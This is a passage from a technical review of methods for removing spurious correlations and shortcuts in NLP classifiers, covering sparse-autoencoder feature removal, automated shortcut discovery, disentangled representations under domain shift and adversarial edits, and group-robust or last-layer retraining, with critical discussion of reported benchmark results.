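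Karvonen and colleagues describe a related problem, feature absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so a feature for "mammal" is redundant whenever the one for "pig" is active. The autoencoder can reduce its sparsity penalty by learning a feature for "mammal except pig" instead. Switching off the "mammal" feature then fails to remove the information that a pig is a mammal, because the "pig" feature still carries it.

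Sparsity does not determine a unique set of features in practice either. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) cites an experiment by Paulo and Belrose in which two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point shared about 30% of their features.

### Removing features that a person judges irrelevant

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use these features to repair a classifier without labels for the unwanted factor. Their procedure, called SHIFT, has four steps:

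1. Find the features that most affect the classifier's output.
2. Have a person inspect each one and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The effect of a feature is the change in the classifier's loss L when the feature drops to zero. Measuring this separately for every feature would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimate it from the slope of the loss:

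L(fᵢ = 0) − L(fᵢ) ≈ −fᵢ · ∂L/∂fᵢ.

Where this is too crude, they combine the slopes at ten points between zero and the feature's actual value.

They tested the procedure on Bias in Bios, the collection of biographies with occupation and gender labels that Saillenfest and Lemberger also used. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The erasure methods of the previous section cannot help because a probe for gender would have the same training labels as a probe for profession, so erasing gender would also erase profession.

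The classifier was a linear layer on Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues had trained autoencoders for the model's components on about 2 billion tokens of general text. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the encoding. The first step found 67 influential features. To interpret a feature, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most and at the words whose probability changed when they removed it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

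The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The middle column compares the classifier's predictions with gender instead of profession, so 50% is ideal:

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
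| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The figures for the original classifier imply that it was right about 99% of the time on male professors and female nurses but only 25% of the time on female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, the corresponding figures are about 95% and 91%. The retraining used the same one-sided data, but most of the gender features were gone, so the classifier could no longer learn the shortcut. The concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by how similar its encoding is to a list of concepts, also needs no gender labels but did less well.

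Removing neurons, the single numbers in the model's own encodings, helped much less, even though the researchers used labels to choose which ones to remove. Almost none of the neurons made sense to a human reader, so a version of SHIFT based on them was not feasible.

SHIFT replaces labels with human judgement. This suits a factor such as gender, which anyone can see is irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. Judging features for negation or word overlap would be harder, because an inference model needs them. The test also favoured SHIFT because the people who judged the features had created the correlation themselves. Someone who did not know what to look for might have judged some features differently. SHIFT can also remove only what the autoencoders capture. Those in the test failed to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variation in the model's encodings, and nobody can inspect that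 part.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the human work. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) describes a version in which a language model judges the features. Scores before and after this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the judge made little difference to which autoencoders did well. But this version used the unwanted factor to preselect the features. *Decoding Dark Matter*, a 2024 paper on autoencoders specialised for rare concepts, reports that SHIFT reduced reliance on gender in Bias in Bios, but the paper used balanced labelled data to choose the features. Both shortcuts give up the procedure's main advantage. Inspecting fewer features would preserve it, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT on the same biographies.

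### A score for removing spurious correlations

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders. They train a probe on data in which two properties coincide, such as profession and gender, and then set to zero the k features most closely tied to the unwanted one. The spurious correlation removal score is

(A_removed − A_biased) / (A_clean − A_biased),

where all three accuracies concern the intended label on balanced data. A_biased is the biased probe's accuracy before the removal, A_removed is its accuracy afterwards, and A_clean is the accuracy of a probe trained without the spurious correlation. A score of 0 means that the removal recovered none of the lost accuracy, and 1 means that it recovered all of it. By this formula, the result of Marks and colleagues without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

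The test uses a second probe, trained on labels for the unwanted factor, to select features. It therefore measures whether an autoencoder isolates a known factor in a few features, not whether anyone could find that factor without labels.

Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 autoencoders of seven types. For most types, the score fell as the number of features grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. They suspect that larger autoencoders split a concept into many narrow features, so removing a fixed number of them leaves more of the concept behind. The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together. It generally improved with size and scored best on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, but had no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

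Chanin's audit casts doubt on these rankings. For a widely used autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, removing ten features gave a score of 0.17 and removing 500 gave 0.35. These are far below 0.86, though the comparison is loose, because Marks and colleagues removed features throughout a small model and this test changes a single layer. Chanin then checked whether the score behaves as a measure of quality should:

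- **During training:** With 500 features removed, the score fell as the autoencoders trained, which would mean that training made them worse. With ten removed, it fell for two of the four.
- **Against known answers:** On artificial encodings with known features, a perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, better autoencoders tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.64).

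The second result may occur because a perfect autoencoder represents the unwanted factor with very few features, so most of the removals affect something else. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score. It remains in use, for example in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared six months after the audit. The audit does not undermine the original SHIFT experiment, which measured the classifier's accuracy directly and removed only features that a person had inspected.

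### Sparse features compared with ordinary probes

If sparse features separate meaningful factors, a classifier that uses only a few of them might also need less data and cope better with distribution shift. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this by comparing such classifiers with ordinary probes of the same encodings. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of wrong labels from 0% to 50%. Adding probes based on sparse features to a collection of standard ones did not improve the results, averaged over the datasets, in any of the three conditions.

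Chanin reports that, in the same study, sparse probes did worse than plain logistic regression under covariate shift, in which the texts change but the rule linking them to labels stays the same. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published similar findings in 2025 for a safety-related probing task, and gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders on several of their benchmark's tasks.

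The result under shift is less surprising given that a sparse probe selects the features that best predict the label in the training data. In Marks and colleagues' data, these would include the features for gender. Separate features protect a classifier only if something other than the training labels determines which of them it may use.

All these comparisons also depend on having labels for the concept. Based on their results, a developer who has such labels has little reason to use a sparse autoencoder, but the comparisons don't test whether one can find a factor that nobody has named. The evidence for that use is encouraging but narrow, since it comes mainly from one pair of professions in one dataset.

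A more recent result suggests caution about what trained features add. Chanin cites 2026 work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on several tests, including sparse probing and editing a model's behaviour.

### Automated discovery of shortcuts

Another approach searches the text, rather than the encoding, for shortcuts. In UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava used to choose the features for their erasure experiments, a language model proposes surface patterns and writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any text. One such program checks whether the premise and the hypothesis share more than two words.

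The language model receives 5,000 training examples without their labels. For MNLI it generated 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the system repaired faulty programs and merged duplicates. The system then uses a statistical test to keep patterns associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another, and selects the ten best.

A pattern can be associated with a label in the data without the classifier using it, so UNMASK runs two further tests. The first uses texts that contain the pattern but have a different label from the one it suggests. A classifier that relies on the pattern will predict the suggested label more often for these texts than for texts without the pattern. In the second test, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the meaning.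 The pattern passes if the rewriting significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the suggested label, by more than 3 percentage points on average. Ravuru and Srivastava examined 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 had kept their correct label.

These are five of the ten patterns for MNLI. The odds ratio measures the association with the label in the data, where 1 means none:

| Pattern | Suggested label | Odds ratio | Change in probability (points) | Used by |
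|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

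Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a model may not use a strong association in the data, but the test may have had too few examples. The average change is close to that for negation, and the pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions. The sentiment words from the erasure experiments are clearer evidence, with odds ratios above 4 but an average change of less than one point.

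Developers can also use the patterns instead of human labels to balance training data. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava used them to define groups and retrained only BERT's classification layer on equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used human labels for the groups mentioned in the comments. The patterns covered six of the eight identities in those labels, all except "male" and "female". A simpler search for single words associated with toxicity found only insults, and balancing on those gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%.

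A debiasing method that used the discovered patterns raised accuracy on HANS, where word overlap is misleading half the time, from 52.4% to 65.0% for BERT and from 74.5% to 78.6% for RoBERTa. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell by at most 1.2 points.

UNMASK can show that a classifier relies on a pattern, but not that it should stop. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing it lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points, though the rewrites often removed other patterns too. Insults often make a comment toxic, so a developer still has to review the list of patterns and decide which are shortcuts, as in SHIFT.

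The search also covers only patterns that a short program can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic and style, so UNMASK would probably miss film genre and much of the difference between dialects.

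## Results on text from outside the training distribution

Many of the tests described so far changed how often a known factor occurred with each label, but took the test texts from the same source as the training texts. Zhang and colleagues did this with film reviews and tweets. Once a model is in use, the text it receives can also differ from the training data in ways that nobody chose or measured. Researchers have also tested separation methods on challenge sets, texts from new domains, and texts that an attacking program has edited.

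### Three kinds of test

| Test | What changes | What an accurate classifier needs |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge set | A known cue no longer points to the right label | Evidence other than the cue |
| New domain | Topics, vocabulary and style | Features that mean the same in both domains |
| Word-level attack | A few words or letters, chosen to make this classifier fail | Predictions that survive the most harmful small edit |

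A classifier can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, a classifier that counts words of praise and complaint learned from film reviews ignores genre, so reversing the link between genre and sentiment does not affect it. But it may fail on reviews of kitchen appliances, because "predictable" is a complaint about a film and praise for an oven. An attacker could also replace "dull" with a synonym it has not learned. A classifier that relies on genre fails when the correlation reverses, but it may resist attacks well, because the plot, characters and names all indicate the genre and changing a few words does not hide it.

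The scores are also calculated differently. On challenge sets and new domains, the score is an average over fixed texts. In an attack, a program uses the classifier's output to edit each text repeatedly until the predicted label changes or no permitted edits remain, so each classifier is tested on different texts. Accuracy under attack is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and throughout it.

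### Challenge sets

Two methods from 2022 try to make the numbers within an encoding independent of one another, without labels for any unwanted factor. Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant*, start with decorrelation, which has three steps:

1. Apply random functions of the form √2 cos(ωa + φ) to each number a in the encoding, where ω comes from a normal distribution and φ from the range 0 to 2π.
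2. Give every training example a weight, and adjust the weights to minimise the covariance between functions of different numbers. Because the functions are nonlinear, this also reduces dependence that ordinary covariance misses.
3. Train the encoder and the classifier on the weighted examples.

They add "purification", which ranks the words of a text by how sensitive the loss is to them and trains the encoding to share information with the highest-ranked words.

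*Kernel-Whitening* (Gao, Dou and colleagues, 2022) builds on whitening, a linear transformation that gives each number in an encoding a variance of 1 and makes the numbers uncorrelated. The kernel version first replaces the encoding with its similarities to a set of reference texts, so it can handle nonlinear relations, and then weights the examples.

Both papers fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and on FEVER, a collection of claims to check against evidence. Besides HANS, the challenge sets were MNLI-hard, which contains the pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis, and two versions of FEVER Symmetric, which pairs claims with evidence for and against them so that the claim's wording gives no clue. The table shows accuracy in percent:

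| Model | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | FEVER | Symmetric 1 | Symmetric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.3 | 75.9 | 61.1 | 85.4 | 55.2 | 63.2 |
| Decorrelation and purification | 83.2 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 84.5 | 65.2 | 69.2 |
| Decorrelation only | 82.6 | 77.1 | 68.7 | 83.6 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| Purification only | 84.7 | 76.8 | 63.2 | 85.9 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Plain whitening | 83.7 | – | 70.4 | 85.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
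| Kernel whitening | 83.9 | – | 70.9 | 87.8 | 66.2 | 70.3 |

The gains are about 9 points on HANS and 6 to 11 on FEVER Symmetric, with a loss of at most about one point on ordinary test data. Most of the gain in Dou and colleagues' method comes from decorrelation. The kernel adds little on HANS, where plain whitening scores within half a point of the kernel version.

The exact size of the gain on HANS is uncertain. Both papers give BERT's baseline as 61.1%, but Ravuru and Srivastava measured 52.4%, and the original HANS study 55%. Gao and colleagues mark the results they produced themselves, and the BERT baseline is not among them. They averaged their results over four random seeds, and Dou and colleagues over five, but neither paper reports the spread, which can be large. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, the debiasing method that did best on HANS with BERT had a standard deviation of 4.4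 points over three seeds, so differences of a point between methods mean little. Dou and colleagues also report different best settings for the two versions of FEVER Symmetric, which suggests that the challenge sets influenced the choice of settings. RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning scores higher on HANS than BERT did with either method.

Neither paper trained a probe for word overlap or negation. Both measured only the covariance between the encoding's numbers, which fell during training. Lower covariance does not establish that the encoding separates the cue from the rest, as the film reviews in the worked example illustrate. Suppose one number records sentiment and another records genre, each as +1 or −1. The two numbers become independent if each review that follows the usual pattern has a weight of 0.59 and each rare review a weight of 3.33. All four combinations of sentiment and genre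 then have the same total weight, and genre no longer helps to predict sentiment.

But suppose that the two numbers are the sum and the difference of sentiment and genre. The difference is zero for every common review, and the sum is zero for every rare one, so the numbers are dependent unless one kind of review has zero weight. As 85% of the reviews are common, the most direct way to reduce the dependence is to give the rare reviews even less weight, which strengthens the shortcut. Decorrelation by weighting can therefore make use of an existing separation, but it can do harm if the encoding doesn't separate the factors. Plain whitening can even mix separate factors. For example, one way of whitening the separated encoding turns the sentiment number into 1.30 × sentiment − 0.53 × genre.

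Gao and colleagues also trained BERT to recognise duplicate questions on the website Quora and tested it on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs with many words in common. BERT recognised 96.9% of the duplicates in PAWS but only 9.8% of the non-duplicates. Kernel whitening raised accuracy on non-duplicates to 43.2% but lowered it on duplicates to 72.7%. The average of the two figures rose from 53.4% to 58.0%, where giving the same answer every time would score 50%. Much of the change therefore came from the model answering "not a duplicate" more often, and its score on ordinary Quora pairs fell by 3.4 points. A version with 64 numbers instead of 384 did better, averaging 61.8% on PAWS and losing only 0.2 points on Quora.

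A gain on HANS may not carry over even to another inference dataset. In Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, the debiasing method that helped BERT most on HANS changed its accuracy on SNLI only from 80.1% to 80.0%. The shortcuts probably still work on SNLI, as they did in the unfamiliar genres of MNLI.

### New domains

Results on reversed shortcuts and natural shifts can differ widely, as they do for invariant risk minimisation, a method that compares several training sources. Grunenwald and colleagues found that it scored 7 to 58 points higher than standard training when they reversed a shortcut, and 2 to 12 points lower on data like the training data. But they also cite WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, on which it had no consistent advantage.

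Wu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Robustness and Generality of NLP Models Using Disentangled Representations*, tested separation on new domains directly. They split an encoding into K parts without saying what each part should record. Each part produces its own scores for the classes, and the model adds these up with learned weights. The researchers tried two penalties to keep the parts different. One is based on the squared (L2) distance between parts:

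L = cross-entropy + β Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

Training minimises L, so this formula as printed pulls the parts together, which is the opposite of its purpose. The other penalty is total correlation, which extends mutual information to more than two variables:

TC = Σᵢ H(zᵢ) − H(z₁, …, z_K),

where H is entropy. It is zero exactly when all the parts are independent, and for two parts it equals their mutual information. Wu and colleagues combine it with an information bottleneck, which adds random noise to the encoding and penalises the amount of information that the encoding keeps about the text.

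Their published formula calculates total correlation separately for each text, where only the noise varies. If the model draws the noise for each part independently, total correlation is zero even when every part encodes the same information. Detecting this duplication would require calculating total correlation across texts. The code may differ from either formula, but neither penalty, as printed, would separate the parts.

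For sentiment, they trained BERT-large on 450,000 Yelp reviews and tested it on about 3,000 Amazon reviews. For fake reviews, they trained on 800 hotel reviews and tested on 400 restaurant reviews. The last two columns of the table come from a different test, in which they trained BERT on SNLI and attacked it by replacing words with synonyms:

| Model | Amazon sentiment | Fake restaurant reviews | SNLI | SNLI under attack |
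|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 87.4 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 43.1 |
| Bottleneck only | 88.5 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 56.5 |
| L2 penalty | 89.2 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 48.1 |
| Bottleneck and total correlation | 89.8 | 89.3 | 89.9 | 62.4 |

The largest gain on a new domain is only 2.4 points, and the bottleneck alone accounts for 1.1 of them. On the restaurant reviews, the full method classifies about seven more reviews correctly than BERT, and about three more than the bottleneck alone. Wu and colleagues give no results for repeated runs and no accuracy on the original domains, so it is unknown whether the method reduces accuracy there. Gains on two tagging tasks and on translation were also small.

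The evidence of separation is a set of heatmaps in which one part responded more to positive words and another to negative ones. This shows a division within the main label, not a separation of the label from an unwanted factor. The model also uses every part to make its prediction, so a part that recorded features specific to Yelp would still affect the result. The gains could therefore come from compression and from averaging several predictions.

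The table is also direct evidence that robustness to a new domain and robustness to attack are different. The L2 penalty did better than the bottleneck on both new domains but more than eight points worse under attack.

### Word-level attacks

In *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao and Mao (2022) tried to separate "robust" from "non-robust" features. A non-robust feature helps predict the label in ordinary text, but an attacker can change it with a small edit. Nobody has labels for such features, so Zhao and Mao attacked the training texts and used a substitute variable, A, which records whether a text was attacked.

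They start from the variation of information, a distance between two variables:

VI(U; V) = H(U) + H(V) − 2 I(U; V).

Let r be the robust part of the encoding, n the non-robust part and X the text. Like any distance, VI satisfies the triangle inequality, so the route from r to n through X is at least as long as the direct one. The difference between them is

VI(X; r) + VI(X; n) − VI(r; n) = 2 H(X) + 2 [ I(r; n) − I(X; r) − I(X; n) ].

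It is zero when the two parts divide the information in the text completely between them. Since H(X) is fixed, training only has to reduce the expression in square brackets. That expression treats r and n alike, so Zhao and Mao bring in the labels. A part cannot contain more information about a label than about the text, so replacing I(X; r) with I(r; Y) and I(X; n) with I(n; A) gives an upper bound, which they minimise:

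I(r; n) − I(r; Y) − I(n; A).

One classifier predicts the main label from r, and another predicts from n whether the text has been attacked. To estimate I(r; n), a third network learns to predict whether r and n come from the same text or were paired by random shuffling, and the encoder learns to make it fail. Zhao and Mao acknowledge that the bound is loose.

They tested BERT on two collections of film reviews, MR and SST-2, and on SNLI. One attack edits letters, and the other replaces words with synonyms. "Augmentation" means adding the attacked texts to ordinary training:

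| Test set | Attack | BERT | Augmentation | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | None | 86.5 | 82.8 | 87.0 |
| MR | Letters | 15.3 | 16.6 | 35.0 |
| MR | Synonyms | 4.4 | 7.1 | 19.3 |
| SST-2 | None | 92.4 | 93.5 | 92.2 |
| SST-2 | Letters | 17.7 | 24.4 | 40.8 |
| SST-2 | Synonyms | 4.4 | 8.3 | 17.8 |
| SNLI | None | 89.1 | 89.6 | 89.7 |
| SNLI | Letters | 6.6 | 17.0 | 24.1 |
| SNLI | Synonyms | 1.7 | 5.1 | 14.6 |

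Separation barely reduced accuracy on unedited text and clearly outperformed augmentation under attack, although the classifier still failed on at least four in five texts under the synonym attack. The same two attacks had supplied the training examples. Separation improved on BERT by an average of 17 points against these attacks, but by about 6 points against four others, where the gain was below 2.5 points in half the cases.

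The comparison with augmentation shows that the benefit does not come merely from training on attacked texts. But Zhao and Mao did not test a version that kept the classifier for attacked texts and dropped only the penalty on I(r; n). The gain could therefore come from the extra training task or from the narrow layer that reduces the robust part to 24 or 32 numbers. Compression alone is an unlikely explanation, because a BERT with an information bottleneck scored only 19.8% on SST-2 under the letter attack. A different separation method, trained without attacked texts, reached 29.8%, which supports the idea that separation itself helps.

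Zhao and Mao did not use a probe to check for leakage. They show two-dimensional plots of the two parts, which they say they hand-picked, and they note that the clusters overlap somewhat. They report no repeated runs, and they chose training checkpoints by test-set accuracy.

Accuracy under attack is also an imperfect measure of understanding, because the edits do not always preserve the meaning. In one example, the attack changes "hopelessly monotonous" to "lethally fanfare". BERT then classifies the review as positive, while the disentangled model still classifies it as negative. The recorded label is negative, but a reader could infer that only from the rest of the sentence.

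### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has applied separation to the detection of AI-generated text, where new domains arise whenever a developer releases a new model. Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Generator Barrier*, treat the choice between "human" and "AI" as the main label and the family of models that wrote the text as the unwanted factor. They trained BERT on text from six families and tested it on a seventh, for each of seven families in turn. Their method beat ordinary BERT every time, by 0.3 to 8.0 points and by 3.8 on average. For two of the held-out families, FLAN-T5 and OPT, they added the components one at a time:

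| Model | FLAN-T5 | OPT |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 60.9 | 82.1 |
| With two parts | 62.0 | 83.7 |
| And an information bottleneck | 65.2 | 87.1 |
| And mixing of parts from different texts | 66.8 | 88.3 |
| And gradient reversal | 68.9 | 89.1 |

Splitting the encoding added only 1 to 2 points, while the bottleneck added more than 3. Gradient reversal, which explicitly removes each factor from the other part, added 2.1 points in one case and 0.8 in the other. Pu and colleagues did not test a bottleneck on an undivided encoding, so compression may explain much of the improvement. With the total held at 12,000 training texts, the method's advantage over BERT on OPT grew from 0.3 points when the texts came from two families to 5.1 points when they came from five.

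They also made random edits to the OPT texts, and their model lost most or all of its advantage over BERT for two of the four kinds of edit. On unedited text, it was 7 points more accurate than BERT. After random insertions it was only 0.6 points better, and after random swaps it was 0.4 points worse. It kept a lead of 8 points after replacements and 11 after deletions. Averaged over the four kinds of edit, its accuracy fell by 17 points and BERT's by 15, although the paper describes their model's drop as smaller. Their model did resist three deliberate attacks better than BERT.

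*DEER* (2025), a related approach to the same task, separates domain-specific knowledge from knowledge that holds across domains. It reports better detection than earlier methods on both familiar and unfamiliar domains.

For sentiment classification, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CURE*, removed information about a review's topic from the encodings of three pretrained models. They took the test data they call out-of-distribution from the same IMDB and Yelp collections as the training data, choosing topics with little connection to sentiment. Accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points on this test data and did not fall on data like the training data. Removing topic information can also remove other useful content, so *CURE* includes a network that reconstructs the original encoding. Without this network, RoBERTa scored 79.8% on the Yelp test, compared with 89.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

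Challenge sets are still useful for testing larger language models. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tested three such models on examples that combine several misleading cues. The models did much worse on these examples than on HANS, and worst when there were five cues. Debiasing methods generally helped, but results with five cues remained poor. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its method, which automatically finds and removes biases in a dataset, beat ordinary fine-tuning on both HANS and PAWS. A rival method that relies on prior knowledge of the biases did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on PAWS, which the paper attributes to applying the same prior knowledge to different tasks.

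## Comparison with methods that leave the encoding whole

Separation changes what the classification layer receives. A developer can instead leave the encoding as it is and change the training data, the loss or the weights of the last layer, so that the classifier stops relying on the unwanted factor Z, which the encoding still contains.

The worked example of film reviews shows why this can be enough. A linear layer that follows the best rule for the training reviews gives genre a weight of ln 5.67 = 1.73 and content a weight of ln 2.33 = 0.85. If we train the same layer on equal numbers of the four kinds of review, genre gets a weight of zero and content keeps its 0.85. The new classifier is right 70% of the time however the correlation changes, and the encoding stays the same.

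### Changing the data or the loss

The simplest way to balance the data is to discard examples until all combinations of Y and Z are equally common. This can waste most of the data, as in MNLI, where one of the six groups is so small that only about 9,100 of 206,175 examples would remain. Weighting keeps every example but counts those from small groups more heavily.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) weights groups by their difficulty instead of their size. It looks for the model with the lowest loss on its worst group:

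min over models of [ max over groups g of E(loss | g) ].

Training alternates between raising the weight of the groups with the highest loss and updating the model on the weighted data. On MNLI, weighting groups by loss differs from weighting them by size, because the hardest group is not the smallest.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, compared several methods using BERT. One of these, "just train twice", trains one model, then trains another with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. It needs no group labels for training.

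| Method | Where it needs group labels | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Nowhere | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| Balancing by discarding | Training and validation data | 68.9 | – | – | – |
| Just train twice | Validation data | 72.6 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |
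| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 14 points without separating anything. But it works only if the groups capture the factor that causes the problem. Zhou and colleagues show what happens otherwise, with an example that we can restate in terms of films. Suppose the reviews come from two websites, each with equal numbers of dramas and horror films:

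| | Positive reviews among dramas | Positive reviews among horror films |
|---|---|---|
| Website A | 100% | 50% |
| Website B | 50% | 0% |

If group DRO uses the websites as its groups and gives A a share q of the total weight, then 50 + 50q percent of the dramas have positive reviews, compared with 50q percent of the horror films. The gap is 50 percentage points for every value of q, because giving A more weight raises the share of positive reviews among dramas as much as among horror films, where they are rare.

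Zhou and colleagues propose group-conditional DRO, which also raises the weight of the hardest examples within each group. They tested both methods with RoBERTa on MNLI and on a collection of tweets labelled normal, spam, abusive or hateful, where a program had estimated each tweet's dialect. The table gives worst-group accuracy, always measured on the correct groups:

| Groups used in training | Standard training | Group DRO | Group-conditional DRO |
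|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, deliberately mixed groups | 70.8 | 69.7 | 75.3 |
| Tweets, by dialect and label | 34.3 | 56.0 | 57.3 |
| Tweets, by dialect only | 34.3 | 35.2 | 48.4 |
| Tweets, automatic clusters | 34.3 | 32.8 | 45.1 |

Group DRO reached 77.9% on MNLI with the correct groups but lost its advantage over standard training with the wrong ones. Group-conditional DRO kept part of the gain, but its average accuracy on tweets grouped by dialect was 72%, compared with 80% for standard training. It also depended indirectly on the correct groups, because the researchers used them in the validation data to select the models.

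### Retraining only the last layer

The method of Kirichenko and colleagues has three steps:

1. Train the whole model in the standard way, shortcut included.
2. Discard the classification layer and freeze the encoder.
3. Train a new linear layer on a small set of other texts in which all groups are equally common.

The method repeats the last step on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights. A penalty on the size of the weights tends to reduce the layer's reliance on numbers that don't help it predict. The result matched group DRO on CivilComments and came within three points of it on MNLI (see the table of methods).

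The encoder must therefore have learned most of what the task requires, even though the original classifier relied on the shortcut. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this more directly in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained encoders with standard training, two kinds of weighting and group DRO, then retrained the last layer of each. On six datasets, including MNLI and CivilComments, no method then beat standard training by more than one or two points. The best group DRO models gained almost nothing from a new last layer, which suggests that group DRO had already weighted the features well. Its advantage over standard training thus came mainly from this weighting rather than from learning better features.

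This weakens the case for separation, at least when the final layer is linear. In the earlier example, the encoding's two numbers are the sum and the difference of sentiment and genre. The encoding is entangled because a change of genre alters both numbers. But adding them and dividing by two gives the sentiment exactly, and a linear layer can learn to do this from balanced data. The layer needs a direction that indicates the label and is unaffected by genre, but that direction doesn't have to match any single number in the encoding.

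Leaving the encoding whole also keeps features that the task needs. Last-layer retraining lowered BERT's average accuracy on MNLI by less than a point, whereas erasing word overlap and negation with LEACE lowered it by about 15 points in Ravuru and Srivastava's experiment. The comparison is loose because the retraining targeted only negation, but the retrained layer could still use negation where it helped.

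### Damage to the encoding

Last-layer retraining cannot recover information that the encoder has lost. Kirichenko and colleagues found such a case with images in which the useful feature was a photograph of a car or truck and the spurious cue was a simple handwritten digit that matched the label perfectly. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer. They trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers instead, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

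Fine-tuning can also change how a model represents words. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) describes an experiment with Amazon reviews chosen so that "book" appeared with positive labels and "movie" with negative ones. After fine-tuning, the words closest to "movie" in RoBERTa's encoding changed from words such as "film" and "music" to words such as "disappointing" and "flawed". In a toxicity task where "people" appeared with toxic labels, the words closest to "people" became insults.

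The paper's remedy, NFL ("doN't Forget your Language"), keeps the model close to its pretrained state. One version freezes the encoder, another penalises changes in its weights, and a third, prompt tuning, trains only a few added vectors that steer the frozen model. The table compares accuracy on data with the training correlation and on texts that contain a cue word without the correlation:

| Method | Reviews, correlated | Reviews, cue misleading or neutral | Toxicity, correlated | Toxicity, cue misleading or neutral |
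|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 86.5 | 50.3 |
| Frozen encoder | 89.5 | 77.3 | 75.3 | 70.3 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 95.3 | 91.3 | 84.8 | 80.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | 93.4 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuning on unbiased data | 94.8 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 82.2 |

The penalty on weight changes beat last-layer retraining by two to three points, although the retraining used the full set of unbiased data and NFL used none. This is evidence that a strong correlation can damage the encoder. Still, last-layer retraining closed about 85% of the gap between standard fine-tuning and fine-tuning on unbiased data, so here too most of the problem lay in the last layer's weights.

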